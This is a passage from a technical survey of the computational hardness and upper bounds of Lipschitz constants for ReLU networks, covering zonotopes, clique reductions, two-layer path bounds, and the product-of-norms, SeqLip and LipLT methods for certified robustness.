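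Some input must also produce the best combination of slopes. The proof uses vectors that span the whole U-dimensional space, so every list of pre-activations comes from some input, and every on-or-off combination occurs. ReLU slopes can only be 0 or 1, but this restriction does not change the maximum, because a convex function on a cube is largest at a corner. A fast algorithm for the Lipschitz constant would therefore also solve the quadratic problem. The 2018 paper then gives two algorithms for upper bounds, AutoLip and SeqLip.

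Expanding the squares gives the previous section's sum over pairs of units, with the slopes as unknowns. Proposition 2.2 bounds each term of that sum separately, but the difficulty lies in choosing all the slopes jointly.

### The longest vector in a zonotope

When all output weights are positive, the network is a convex function and the problem has a simple geometric form. A positive output weight can be absorbed into the unit's weight row, so we can take all output weights to be 1. The gradient is then the sum of the rows $u_r$ of the units that are on. If each unit may contribute any fraction of its row, the possible sums fill a shape called a zonotope, which is a sum of line segments:

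$$Z=\Big\{\sum_{r=1}^{U}\lambda_r u_r \;:\; 0\le\lambda_r\le 1\Big\}$$

The Euclidean Lipschitz constant is the length R of the longest vector in Z. *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify* (Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana, 2026) gives a short proof for networks without added constants. The output of one unit, $\max(0,u_r\cdot x)$, is the largest value of $\lambda\,u_r\cdot x$ for λ between 0 and 1. The whole network therefore computes the largest value of $z\cdot x$ over all z in Z. A change δ in the input changes each $z\cdot x$ by at most $R\,\|\delta\|_2$, and so changes the output by at most that much. A step of length 1 from the origin along the longest vector raises the output from 0 to at least R.

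For the three-unit network of the previous section, with rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 1), the zonotope is a hexagon with corners (0, 0), (1, 0), (1, 1), (0, 2), (−1, 2) and (−1, 1). These corners are the gradients of the six combinations that occur. The longest is (−1, 2), and its length, √5, is the global constant found earlier. The two combinations that no input produces both give (0, 1), the center of the hexagon. They do not affect the maximum length, because the point of a zonotope farthest from the origin is always a corner.

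When some output weights are negative, a search over all on/off combinations of the units can overestimate the constant, because it includes combinations that no input produces. For example, the network max(0, x) − max(0, −x) returns x, so its constant is 1. Each unit contributes a slope of 1 when it is on, so the search would return 2, although no input switches both units on.

For a convex network with few inputs, listing the corners is much quicker than trying all combinations. A zonotope from U segments in d dimensions has at most

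$$2\sum_{j=0}^{d-1}\binom{U-1}{j}$$

corners, which grows like $U^{d-1}$ when d is fixed. With 100 units and two inputs there are at most 200, instead of 2^100 combinations. With ten inputs the limit is already about 3.8 trillion. For 784 pixels and 1,024 units it is almost 2^1024, so nothing is gained. For general networks with one hidden layer, which may have negative output weights and added constants, Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, list the regions in which no unit switches and compare their gradients. This takes about $U^d$ steps, apart from a factor polynomial in the size of the network.

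For convex networks, the constant is easy to compute under two norms. For p = 1, it is the largest absolute value of any gradient entry. Entry i is largest when exactly the units with a positive i-th weight are on, and most negative when exactly those with a negative i-th weight are on. The constant therefore has an exact closed form as the largest of 2d sums in absolute value. For p = ∞, the constant is the largest sum of the absolute values of the entries. One can fix the sign of each entry, find the units that maximize the signed sum, and repeat this for all $2^d$ choices of signs. In the three-unit example, the constant is 2 for p = 1 and 3 for p = ∞. Froese and colleagues extend both methods to convex networks of any depth by replacing the sums with linear programs.

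These norms are easier because each is the largest of finitely many linear functions of the gradient, and we can maximize a single linear function by considering each unit separately. Euclidean length is the largest of infinitely many such functions, one for each direction. With two inputs, checking a grid of one direction per degree gives the constant to within 0.004%, but the number of directions needed for a given accuracy grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

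### Hard even with few inputs

The 2018 reduction needs at least as many inputs as hidden units, so it left open whether the constant can be computed efficiently for networks with few inputs. Parameterized complexity, which studies how running time depends on one chosen number, makes this question precise. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable in d if some algorithm solves it in $g(d)\cdot N^c$ steps, where N is the size of the network's description, g is any function and the exponent c does not depend on d. The method for p = ∞ runs within such a bound, but listing the corners does not, because d appears in the exponent of U. With 1,000 units and ten inputs, the p = ∞ method needs sums with about a million terms in total, while $U^{d-1}$ is $10^{27}$.

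A problem is W[1]-hard if a fixed-parameter algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in the class W[1]. One problem in this class is clique, which means deciding whether a graph contains k nodes that are all connected to each other, with k as the parameter. Most researchers believe that no W[1]-hard problem has a fixed-parameter algorithm, an assumption they write as FPT ≠ W[1].

A list of open problems at the 2025 Conference on Learning Theory included whether computing the Lipschitz constant is fixed-parameter tractable in the input dimension. Froese and colleagues proved that the problem is W[1]-hard with respect to that dimension for networks with one hidden layer. They also extended NP-hardness from p = 2 to every p in (0, ∞], including p < 1, where the p-norm is not strictly a norm.

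Froese and colleagues start from the problem of finding a clique with one node of each color in a graph whose nodes have k colors. They give each node a whole number as its code, chosen so that different pairs of nodes have different sums. The network has one input per color. Three of its ReLU units can form a spike, which rises from 0 to 1 near one point and falls back to 0. For each color, the network has spikes at the codes of that color's nodes. For each pair of colors, it has spikes wherever the two inputs add up to the sum of the codes of two connected nodes of those colors. This makes T = k + k(k − 1)/2 groups of spikes, and all T groups can be positive at once only at an input that encodes a clique.

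One more input shifts all the others together, so the slopes of the spikes add up in a single direction. If the graph has the clique, the Lipschitz constant is at least 8T². If not, at least one group is flat at every input, and the constant is at most 8T² − 8. For three colors, these bounds are 288 and 280. Computing the constant exactly for this network, which has only k + 1 inputs, would therefore determine whether the clique exists.

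These spikes need negative output weights, since a sum of ReLU units with positive weights is convex and cannot curve downward. The 2018 reduction uses only output weights of 1, so NP-hardness already covered convex networks, but the case of few inputs remained open. Several groups settled it independently in August 2026. Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana proved W[1]-hardness for the Euclidean constant, even if all output weights are 1 and each unit depends on at most nine inputs. Das, Froese and colleagues (2026) proved W[1]-hardness for the L_p constant, for every rational p strictly between 1 and ∞, in *Parameterized Complexity of L_p-Lipschitz Constants for Input Convex Neural Networks*. They report that an AI pipeline had also found a proof for the Euclidean case.

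Units in a convex network switch independently, but a clique requires choosing exactly one node of each color. All the proofs solve this problem with points on or near a circle. Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana place one point per candidate on half a circle, add the opposite points, and join them into a polygon. Half of the polygon's edges serve as weight rows, and the sum of these segments is the polygon itself, apart from a shift. Only its corners reach the circle, so the longest vectors correspond to single candidates. Extra coordinates carry labels that make the total longest when the choices in different polygons are compatible.

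Their result also applies to the local constant on a ball around the origin. If the network has no bias terms, every region where no unit switches extends outward from the origin, so even a tiny ball around the origin intersects all of them. Restricting the search to a ball, as the certified radius allows, therefore does not remove the difficulty.

Approximation is more promising for convex networks. For any fixed accuracy, such as 1%, fixed-parameter algorithms can approximate the Euclidean constant. But Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana proved that, if FPT ≠ W[1], high accuracy requires much more computation as the dimension d grows. Under that assumption, no deterministic algorithm can reach every relative error ε in a number of steps bounded by g(d) times a fixed power of N and 1/ε, for any function g.

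### With two hidden layers, even approximation is hard

For general networks, a second hidden layer rules out even very rough approximations. Removing the extra shifting input from the spike network and subtracting T − 1 from its output gives a function that reaches 1 if the graph has the clique and never exceeds 0 otherwise. This function then passes through one more ReLU unit, which forms a second hidden layer. If there is no clique, the final output is 0 everywhere, so the Lipschitz constant is 0. If there is one, the output is positive at some inputs and 0 at others, so the constant is positive.

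An algorithm guaranteed to be within a factor of ten, or even a million, must return 0 in the first case and a positive number in the second, so it would solve the clique problem. Froese and colleagues conclude that approximating the constant within any factor is NP-hard and W[1]-hard. Unless P = NP, any fast method for computing upper bounds must therefore return a positive number for some networks whose true constant is 0.

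With one hidden layer, it is easy to check whether the Lipschitz constant is 0. Each unit creases the output along the line or plane where its pre-activation is zero, and only units with the same crease can cancel it. An algorithm can group the units by crease, check that the creases in each group cancel, and then check that the remaining linear function is flat. This doesn't work with two hidden layers, because finding out whether a second-layer unit is ever on is a hard problem.

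Jordan and Dimakis had proved a slightly weaker result in 2020, for p = 1 and p = ∞. They start from the problem of finding the largest independent set, a set of nodes in a graph with no connections between them. Their network has one input for each node, and a unit in the second hidden layer is on only if its node's input is close to 1 and its neighbors' inputs are all close to −1. For p = ∞, each unit that is on adds 1 to the gradient norm, so the largest gradient norm, which is the Lipschitz constant, equals the size of the largest independent set. Therefore, no fast algorithm can guarantee an estimate of the constant within a factor much smaller than the size of the network's description.

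Having few inputs helps even less in deeper networks. Froese and colleagues show that with no limit on the number of layers, approximating the Lipschitz constant within any factor is NP-hard even for networks with a single input.

### What the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis changes

Some of these papers also concluded that listing regions or corners is essentially the fastest exact method. They relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the assumption that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in $2^{o(n)}$ steps, where o(n) stands for anything that grows more slowly than n. 3-SAT is the problem of choosing true or false for n variables to satisfy a list of conditions on three variables each. All of these papers appeared before October 2026 and treat the hypothesis as open. That month an OpenAI system refuted it with a machine-checked proof, which the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow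 discussed in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Anthropic published its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). We therefore have to sort the results by what they assume.

| What no algorithm can do | Networks | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Find the exact constant in polynomial time | One hidden layer, every p | P ≠ NP |
| Find it in $g(d)\cdot N^c$ steps | One hidden layer, every p; if convex, rational p strictly between 1 and ∞ | FPT ≠ W[1] |
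| Approximate it within any factor in polynomial time | Two hidden layers, every p | P ≠ NP |
| Find it in $g(d)\cdot N^{o(d)}$ steps | Same as in the second row | Exponential Time Hypothesis (refuted) |

The refutation removes support only for the last row. An algorithm whose exponent grows like √d instead of d is now conceivable, since W[1]-hardness rules out only exponents that do not depend on d. But the refutation does not provide such an algorithm, because the proofs turn a fast method for Lipschitz constants into a fast method for 3-SAT, not the reverse.

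The hypothesis also implied FPT ≠ W[1], so its failure removes one argument for that assumption. This does not show that the two classes are equal, because the implication holds in only one direction. The W[1]-hardness proofs do not use the hypothesis.

Jordan and Dimakis assume the Exponential Time Hypothesis in their 2020 theorem, but their proof relies only on the largest independent set being hard to approximate. They cite a 2007 theorem by David Zuckerman showing that this approximation is NP-hard. Their result therefore holds if P ≠ NP, and Froese and colleagues describe it as an NP-hardness result.

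### Trained networks need not be the hard cases

Because the problem is NP-hard, no polynomial-time algorithm computes the exact constant for every network unless P = NP. The hardness proofs use networks whose weights encode graphs, and there is no particular reason to expect training on images to produce similar weights.

The problem is easy for some weights. Suppose all output weights are positive and no two weight rows have a negative inner product. Then no $\beta_{rm}$ is negative, so switching on another unit never shortens the gradient, and the gradient is longest when every unit is on. If there are no biases, the sum of all weight rows is an input that turns every unit on. The formula of Proposition 2.2 is exact on any ball containing such an input.

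Exact computation has also succeeded on small trained networks. Jordan and Dimakis exactly solved the ones-and-sevens networks, which have about $10^{18}$ on-or-off combinations. But the running times varied by about as much as their average, and Jordan and Dimakis did not expect the method to scale to the largest image classifiers.

The hardness of computing the exact constant does not imply that upper bounds for one hidden layer must be loose. In the clique construction, the two values that an algorithm must tell apart differ by less than 3% for three colors, and by even less for more colors. An upper bound that is always within 3% of the true constant would be excellent for certifying a radius, but it could not distinguish the two values.

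## What breaks when a second hidden layer is added

Neither of the two papers that contrast one hidden layer with several proves that a closed-form bound is impossible for deeper networks. Hein and Andriushchenko wrote that their technique works "in principle" for any number of layers, but that the computation grows rapidly because one has to treat almost every path through the network separately. Weng and colleagues remarked in one sentence of their survey of earlier work that a closed form is "hard to derive" for deeper networks, and gave no argument for it. The hardness results of the previous section do not prove impossibility either, because they rule out fast methods that are accurate for every network but not formulas that overestimate.

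The derivation of Proposition 2.2 relies on four properties of networks with one hidden layer. Every pre-activation is a linear function of the input, so we know its exact range over a ball. That range determines the range of each slope. Each term of the gradient is a fixed vector times a single slope. The squared gradient has few enough pairs of terms for a computer to enumerate.

### The gradient with two hidden layers

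Suppose the outputs of the first hidden layer feed a second one, and write $a_{sr}$ for the weight from first-layer unit r to second-layer unit s. Leaving out added constants, the pre-activation of unit s at a point y is

$$t_s(y)=\sum_{r} a_{sr}\,\sigma(u_r\cdot y)$$

With $v_s=w_{cs}-w_{js}$ for the difference between the two output weights of unit s, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla f_c(y)-\nabla f_j(y)=\sum_{s}\sum_{r} v_s\,a_{sr}\,\sigma'(t_s(y))\,\sigma'(u_r\cdot y)\,u_r$$

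Each term belongs to one path, which runs from the input through unit r and unit s to the score difference.

The first-layer pre-activations are still linear in the input, but $t_s$ is not. In a ReLU network it bends wherever a first-layer unit switches on or off, and since the weights $a_{sr}$ can have either sign, its largest value may lie anywhere in the ball. Finding that value exactly is hard in general, which is why even rough approximation of the Lipschitz constant is hard with two hidden layers. On a ball where no first-layer ReLU unit switches, $t_s$ is linear and its exact range can be computed, but Croce and colleagues found that such balls are tiny in ordinarily trained networks.

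The simplest substitute is to bound each first-layer output separately. The output of unit r lies between $\sigma(u_r\cdot x-R\|u_r\|_2)$ and $\sigma(u_r\cdot x+R\|u_r\|_2)$. The upper limit on $t_s$ uses the larger value wherever $a_{sr}$ is positive and the smaller value wherever it is negative, and the lower limit does the reverse. The resulting interval contains every value that $t_s$ takes in the ball, but usually many others too, because there may be no single input that brings all the first-layer units to the chosen ends at once. With one hidden layer, the range of each unit was exact and only their combination was inconsistent, whereas with two, the ranges of the second-layer units are usually too wide already.

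The range of the slope still follows from the two ends of the interval, because the slope increases with the pre-activation. This range is valid, but it can be too wide because the interval is overestimated. For ReLU, the overestimate affects the slope range only if the interval wrongly extends past zero. In that case, a unit that is always off gets an upper slope of 1 instead of 0, and a unit that is always on gets a lower slope of 0 instead of 1.

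Each gradient term also becomes a fixed vector times a product of two slopes, and all the paths through a second-layer unit share that unit's slope. Bounding the terms separately can again treat the unit as on in one term and off in another, and this can now happen in far more pairs of terms. In a network with one hidden layer of 1,024 units, each unit appears in 2,047 of the pairs of terms in the squared gradient. With two such layers, each second-layer unit appears in about 2.1 billion.

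The total number of pairs also grows rapidly. One layer of 1,024 units has about a million pairs of units. Two such layers have about a million paths, and therefore about 1.1 trillion pairs of paths. A third layer of the same width would raise the number of pairs to more than a quintillion.

### Two units that cancel

A network with a single input shows the effect of the wider ranges. Both of its first-layer units compute max(0, x). A second-layer ReLU unit receives the first output minus the second, minus 0.5, and the score difference is this unit's output plus a constant. The two first-layer outputs are always equal, so the second-layer pre-activation is −0.5 at every input. The unit is therefore always off, and the true Lipschitz constant is 0.

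At the input x = 1 with R = 0.9, each first-layer output ranges from 0.1 to 1.9. If we treat the two ranges as independent, the second-layer pre-activation could range from 0.1 − 1.9 − 0.5 = −2.3 to 1.9 − 0.1 − 0.5 = 1.3, so the second-layer unit gets a lower slope of 0 and an upper slope of 1. The two paths have coefficients 1 and −1. Each path contributes 1 to the squared gradient when paired with itself. The two cross terms should contribute −1 each, but the lower slope of 0 removes them. The sum is therefore 2, and the bound is √2. The product bound is larger, at 2, because both weight matrices have norm √2 and the output weight is 1.

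Adding the two paths before bounding them gives the right answer. Both first-layer units are on throughout the ball, so their slopes are 1, and both paths are multiplied by the slope of the same second-layer unit. Their coefficients sum to 1 − 1 = 0, so the gradient is 0 whatever the second-layer slope is.

This does not require exact duplicates. If the second unit computes max(0, 1.1x) instead, bounding path by path gives √(1 + 1.21) ≈ 1.49, while adding the coefficients first gives 0.1. The true constant on the ball is still 0. But paths can be added this way only if their slopes are known to agree. Once first-layer units can switch at different points of the ball, there is no single combined coefficient, and the paths may cancel at some inputs but not at others.

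### Adding up the paths without listing them

The number of paths is less of an obstacle than it looks, because we can group them by the first-layer unit they pass through. For each first-layer unit r, let $P_r$ be the sum of all positive coefficients $v_s a_{sr}$, each multiplied by the upper slope of unit s. Let $N_r$ be the same sum for the absolute values of the negative coefficients. If $u_r\cdot u_m$ is positive, two paths through r and m reinforce each other when their coefficients have the same sign. Together, all such pairs contribute

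$$(P_rP_m+N_rN_m)\,(u_r\cdot u_m)\,s_r^+s_m^+$$

to the bound on the squared gradient, where $s_r^+$ is again the upper slope of unit r. If $u_r\cdot u_m$ is negative, the paths with opposite signs reinforce each other, and $P_rN_m+N_rP_m$ takes the place of the first bracket. The opposing pairs follow the same pattern with lower slopes. The 1.1 trillion pairs of paths thus reduce to about a million pairs of first-layer units. Luo and colleagues prove a related identity for networks made of modules: a sum over all paths equals a total that one can build up node by node.

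An explicit formula therefore exists for two hidden layers. It combines the ends of the first-layer ranges, the resulting limits on $t_s$, the slopes at those limits, and the grouped sum. It uses the input, needs no search, and takes only a few times as long to evaluate as Proposition 2.2. Similar formulas could be written for three or ten layers, but the expression would nest deeper with each layer, and a recursion over layers would be the natural way to state it. The description "hard to derive" is too pessimistic if taken literally.

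With a second hidden layer, the bound loosens much faster as the radius R grows. When R shrinks to zero, the formula still gives the exact gradient, as with one hidden layer. A rough calculation shows the difference on large balls for a network with 784 inputs, 1,024 units per hidden layer, output weights of 1 or −1 at random, and all other weights drawn independently from a normal distribution. If the ball is so large that every unit might be on or off, bounding pair by pair gives about 1.8 times the product of norms with one hidden layer and about 23 times with two. The positive and negative paths between the layers largely cancel in the actual network, but the formula adds up the reinforcing pairs in full and drops the opposing ones. Trained weights are not random, so the factor for a trained network may be quite different, but there is no reason to expect the cancellation to disappear.

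### Analytic bounds for deep networks

Several papers present analytic Lipschitz bounds for deep networks, but these bounds either treat each layer separately or do not depend on the input. They therefore don't contradict the claim that the 2017 formula has no deep counterpart.

Avant and Morgansen (2020), in *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of affine-ReLU functions*, bound one layer at a time. For a weight matrix followed by ReLU, they compute the highest value each pre-activation can reach over the ball of inputs. They then set to zero the rows of units that cannot activate and take the spectral norm of the resulting matrix. A refinement averages this norm as the ball's radius grows from zero to its full value and more units become able to activate. If the layer's constant is L, a perturbation of length ε changes the layer's output by at most Lε, which becomes the radius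 of the ball for the next layer. The bound for the network is the product of the layer constants.

The computation took 2 seconds for a small MNIST network, 58 seconds for a CIFAR-10 network and 72 minutes for AlexNet. The bounds were well below the ordinary product of norms for small perturbations and approached it for large ones. Avant and Morgansen expected that combining layers in this way "almost certainly leads to an overly conservative bound", especially in deeper networks.

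One step of the 2020 method is unsafe as written because it allows only non-negative perturbations after a ReLU layer. The layer's outputs are non-negative, but a perturbation is the difference between two outputs, so it can be negative. Suppose a unit outputs 1 at the original input, and a unit in the next layer receives 0.5 minus that output. Lowering the first unit's output below 0.5 switches the second unit on, yet the method would class the second unit as always off.

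The follow-up, Avant and Morgansen (2021), in *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks*, does not make this assumption. It also gives each unit a factor between 0 and 1 instead of merely keeping or deleting its row. If a pre-activation is $y_0$ at the original input and can rise to at most $\bar y$, the factor is

$$r=\frac{\max(0,\bar y)-\max(0,y_0)}{\bar y-y_0}$$

For example, a unit that starts at −1 and can reach 0.5 gets a factor of 0.5/1.5 = 1/3. The layer constant is the spectral norm of the weight matrix with each row multiplied by its factor and the columns for always-zero inputs removed. For max-pooling layers, which keep only the largest value in each small window of an image, the bound uses their global constants. When the windows are 3 × 3 pixels and move two pixels at a time, that constant is 2, because one pixel can be the maximum of four windows.

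These factors are valid because Avant and Morgansen define the local constant by changes from the original input rather than between any two points of the ball, which is enough to certify a radius. On the three-unit network used earlier to test Proposition 2.2, their method certifies a radius of 1.05, compared with 0.82 from the proposition and 1.00 from the exact local constant between arbitrary points.

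On AlexNet and VGG-16, another large image classifier, they reported bounds orders of magnitude tighter than the product of global constants, and the largest guaranteed radii known at the time for networks of that size. But the method composes per-layer bounds. Each factor is explicit once we know the ball entering that layer, and that ball depends on all the earlier factors. The method takes a separate norm for each layer, so it does not account for cancellation between layers. In the cancelling network, the first layer has constant √2. The second-layer unit starts at −0.5 and could apparently reach 1.3, so its factor is 1.3/1.8 = 0.72, and the bound for the whole network is 1.44.

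The methods in Pintore and Després (2024), in *Computable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, do multiply layers together, but they ignore the input. They start from the Jacobian of a network with ℓ hidden layers,

$$W_\ell D_\ell W_{\ell-1}D_{\ell-1}\cdots D_1W_0$$

where the W are the weight matrices and each D is a diagonal matrix containing the slopes of one layer. An earlier technique by Combettes and Pesquet writes each D as half the identity matrix plus half a matrix Z with entries between −1 and 1. It then multiplies everything out. For two hidden layers, this gives the bound

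$$\tfrac14\big(\|W_2W_1W_0\|+\|W_2W_1\|\,\|W_0\|+\|W_2\|\,\|W_1W_0\|+\|W_2\|\,\|W_1\|\,\|W_0\|\big)$$

Where the identity is between two weight matrices, the matrices multiply directly, so opposing weights cancel before the norm is taken. The resulting bound is never larger than the product bound, which is the last of the four terms. With one hidden layer, the bound uses the same split of ReLU into z/2 and |z|/2 that gave 2.5 for the three-unit network.

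Pintore and Després add a second idea for p = 1 and p = ∞. In these norms, taking the absolute value of every entry in a matrix doesn't change its norm. Multiplying the absolute-value matrices adds up the sizes of all paths, and the resulting bound cannot exceed the product bound. In the Euclidean norm, taking absolute values can increase the norm, which is why path-by-path bounds can be so loose there. Their best bound, K₄, combines the two ideas by multiplying out as before, then taking absolute values of the merged blocks.

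How much this helps depends heavily on the weights. For 1,000 small random networks with two hidden layers, K₄ averaged 29% of the product bound in the ∞-norm, compared with 45% for the Combettes–Pesquet bound. The best possible value when every slope may vary freely was 14%. For a network with six hidden layers constructed to approximate x², K₄ gave the true Lipschitz constant, 1.98, while the product bound gave 2,049 and the Combettes–Pesquet bound gave 66. With different weights that compute the same function, K₄ was no longer exact and grew linearly with depth.

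On convolutional networks trained on MNIST, the improvement from K₄ was too small to make certification practical. For the smallest network, trained without regularization, K₄ reduced the ∞-norm bound from about 76,000 to 8,200. Certifying a prediction against changes of up to 0.1 per pixel would still require the highest class score to exceed the next by more than 1,600. The method of handling max-pooling affected the result even more than the choice of bound. Splitting the maximum differently into a fixed and a variable part raised K₄ to about 920,000, far above the product bound under the better split.

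The Combettes–Pesquet bound and K₄ are closed forms in the same sense as the product bound, but they have $2^\ell$ terms.

A third construction, LipLT, avoids the exponential number of terms. Fazlyab, Entesari and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization*, split each ReLU as Combettes and Pesquet do, but compute a constant for each layer from those of all earlier layers. The bound, which they call analytic, is therefore computed recursively. The number of matrix norms it needs grows with the square of the depth, and a graphics processor can compute many of them in parallel. For ordinary feed-forward ReLU networks, writing out the recursion gives exactly the Combettes–Pesquet sum, so that sum can also be computed without enumerating its $2^\ell$ terms.

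Fazlyab and colleagues apply LipLT directly to score differences. On an MNIST network, the average bound over all pairs of classes was 266 with the product of norms and 64 with LipLT. At a Euclidean radius of 1.58, the product bound certified barely 1% of the test images, while LipLT certified 63%. They had trained the network to have large certified radii as measured by LipLT, which favors their method, so the gain may be smaller on an ordinarily trained network.

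The cancelling network shows the differences between these bounds on a single example:

| Bound | Uses the input | Form | Value (true constant 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of norms | No | One expression | 2 |
| Avant and Morgansen, 2021 | Yes | One factor per layer, each dependent on the last | 1.44 |
| Path by path | Yes | One expression for a given depth | 1.41 |
| Combettes–Pesquet, K₄ and LipLT | No | Sum of $2^\ell$ terms, or a recursion | 1 |
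| Adding the coefficients first | Yes | Only where the slopes agree | 0 |

Any method that lets every slope vary freely between 0 and 1 gives a bound of at least 1 here, because the gradient would have length 1 if the second-layer unit and only one of the first-layer units were on. To rule out that combination, a method has to use the fact that the two first-layer units always switch together, or that the second-layer unit never switches on. Avant and Morgansen's method uses the input but takes the norm of each layer separately. The other two constructions merge layers but do not use the input or the added constants.

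## Multiplying layer norms: how loose the bound is and when it becomes tight

The simplest Lipschitz bound for deep networks multiplies the norms of the weight matrices. If one function stretches distances by at most $L_1$ and the next by at most $L_2$, applying both stretches them by at most $L_1L_2$. A weight matrix stretches Euclidean distances by at most its spectral norm, and ReLU, softplus and most other common activation functions do not stretch them at all. A network with weight matrices $M_1,\dots,M_K$ therefore satisfies

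$$L\;\le\;\prod_{k=1}^{K}\|M_k\|_2$$

Scaman and Virmaux believe that this product bound, from *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, was the first upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of a neural network. Their generalization, AutoLip, applies to any program built from differentiable steps. It multiplies the constants of successive steps and adds the results where branches meet. A feed-forward network has no branches, so AutoLip gives the same product bound.

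### When the product is exact

Each matrix $M_k$ has a unit vector $v_k$ that it stretches most, and $M_kv_k=\|M_k\|_2\,u_k$, where $u_k$ is the unit vector in the direction of the output. A small change in the input can grow by the full product of the norms only if it points along $v_1$. It then leaves the first matrix along $u_1$, and the activations multiply each of its coordinates by a slope between 0 and 1. It must reach the second matrix without having shrunk and pointing along $v_2$, and so on through the network.

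Multiplying a vector's entries by slopes between 0 and 1 preserves its length only if the slope is 1 at every non-zero entry, which leaves the vector unchanged. The product bound for a ReLU network is therefore exact only if each $u_k$ equals $v_{k+1}$ up to sign and some input turns on all the units where these vectors have non-zero entries. If a matrix stretches several directions by the same maximum factor, any of them can be used, which makes the conditions easier to meet.

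The network with eight hidden units from the comparison with Proposition 2.2 meets both conditions. Its first matrix stretches (1, 1, 1, 1) most and turns it into a vector with eight equal entries. The output weights are all 1, so the output layer stretches that vector's direction most. The input (1, 1, 1, 1) also turns every unit on.

The bound of 3 is not tight for the three-unit network. Its first matrix stretches (−1, 1) most and maps it to the direction (−1, 1, 2)/√6, while the output weights respond most to (1, 1, 1)/√3. The inner product of these two directions is 0.47 with all units on and 0.71 with the first unit off, so a change along (−1, 1) grows by at most 0.71 × 3 = 2.12. The true constant is slightly larger, √5 ≈ 2.24, because the input direction that grows most, (−1, 2), also has a component along the direction that the matrix stretches less.

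### Misaligned directions and the factor 1/π

Scaman and Virmaux argued that $u_k$ and $v_{k+1}$ are usually poorly aligned in deep networks. Activations can turn $u_k$ toward $v_{k+1}$ by shrinking individual coordinates, but only to a limited extent. They calculated how much length remains if the two directions are independent and random.

In a layer of n units, the inner product of the two directions is a sum of n products, one per unit, each equally likely to be positive or negative. The most favorable slopes keep the positive products and remove the negative ones. The entries of a random direction have an average size of about $\sqrt{2/(\pi n)}$, so each product has an average size of about 2/(πn). The n sizes add up to about 2/π, and the positive products make up half of that, so the best achievable overlap approaches 1/π, or about 0.32, in wide layers.

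A network with K weight matrices has K − 1 activation layers, so the product bound would be too large by a factor of about $\pi^{K-1}$, which is almost 100 for five matrices.

The calculation also assumes that each matrix stretches one direction far more than all others. Otherwise, a change that misses the most-stretched direction may still grow almost as much along the second-most-stretched one. According to the theorem in the 2018 paper, if the second-largest stretch in every matrix is a tenth of the largest, the guaranteed factor per activation layer is 0.54 instead of 0.32. If it is half the largest, the theorem no longer guarantees any reduction.

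The loss can also exceed π per layer, because the calculation uses the best slope for each unit, and there may be no input that produces these slopes. With all slopes equal to 1, two random directions in a layer of 1,000 units typically overlap by only about 0.03. But in trained networks, neighboring layers have adapted to each other, so their directions are not independent.

### SeqLip and the measurements of 2018

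Scaman and Virmaux designed SeqLip to recover some of this loss. Any matrix can be written as a rotation or reflection, a separate stretch along each axis, and another rotation or reflection. SeqLip takes the square roots of the stretches in each middle matrix and assigns one copy to the activation layer before it and one to the activation layer after it. This splits the Jacobian into blocks with one activation layer each. SeqLip then searches for the activation slopes that maximize each block's norm and multiplies the maxima.

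Each unit has a single slope within its block, so opposing weights can cancel there. The three-unit network consists of a single block, and trying all eight on-or-off combinations gives √5, the exact constant. Trying every combination is feasible for layers of up to about 20 ReLU units. For wider layers, a version called Greedy SeqLip searches for the slopes by gradient ascent.

To measure how loose the bounds are, Scaman and Virmaux trained networks with 20 ReLU units per layer on 15,000 points from a random smooth function of two variables. With only two inputs, they could closely approximate the true Lipschitz constant by evaluating the gradient on a fine grid.

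| Layers | Product bound | SeqLip | Grid search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33.0 | 21.5 | 6.6 |
| 5 | 134 | 72.9 | 7.1 |
| 7 | 295 | 130 | 6.5 |
| 10 | 19,248 | 2,463 | 17.1 |

The product bound is about 5 times too large with four layers and about 1,100 times too large with ten. SeqLip reduces the ten-layer bound by a factor of 7.8, which still leaves it 144 times too large. The misalignment between neighboring layers that SeqLip captures therefore accounts for only a small part of the excess. SeqLip also allows activation slopes that no input produces, and it sets each layer's slopes independently.

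For a ten-layer convolutional network trained on MNIST, the product bound was 4.5 million and Greedy SeqLip gave 820,000. The largest gradient that simulated annealing found was 108. The true constant is probably higher, because on the ten-layer network with two inputs, simulated annealing found only 5.8 while the grid search found 17.1.

For the image classifier AlexNet, the product bound was 36 million, and Greedy SeqLip reduced it to 5.5 million. The lower figure is not a proven bound, because gradient ascent can miss the activation slopes that give the largest value and the calculation used only the 200 largest singular values of each layer. On layers small enough to check, the search came within 1% of the correct maximum. Scaman and Virmaux left open whether AlexNet's true Lipschitz constant is close to either figure.

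*On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) compared layer-by-layer bounds with the largest ratio of output change to input change found in a sample of inputs. For AlexNet, the bound was 2,510, about 340,000 times the largest observed ratio of 0.0073. For GoogleNet, a deeper image classifier, the bound was 9.7 trillion, about 200 trillion times the largest observed ratio of 0.048. Sampling can miss the inputs where the output changes fastest, so these figures probably overstate how loose the bounds are. The two papers' bounds for AlexNet differ by a factor of about 14,000, presumably because they used different trained weights and treated the layers differently.

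The certified radius depends on the margin as well as the Lipschitz bound, so a large bound does not by itself mean a small radius. Doubling the last weight matrix doubles both the bound and the margin, which leaves the radius and the predictions unchanged. *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks* (2017) tracked AlexNet during training on CIFAR-10. The product of norms kept growing after the gap between training and test error had leveled off, but the product divided by the margins fell. Part of the growth in the product therefore came from larger scores, which do not reduce the certified radius.

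### Random networks

*Upper and Lower Bounds for the Lipschitz Constant of Random Neural Networks* (Geuchen, Stöger and colleagues, 2023) proves bounds on the true constant for ReLU networks with random weights. The networks have d inputs and N units per hidden layer. Their weights are drawn from normal distributions, with variance 2/N in the hidden layers and 1 in the output layer. With one hidden layer, the constant is very likely to lie between $\sqrt d/(4\sqrt2)$ and $C\sqrt d$, where C depends on neither d nor N.

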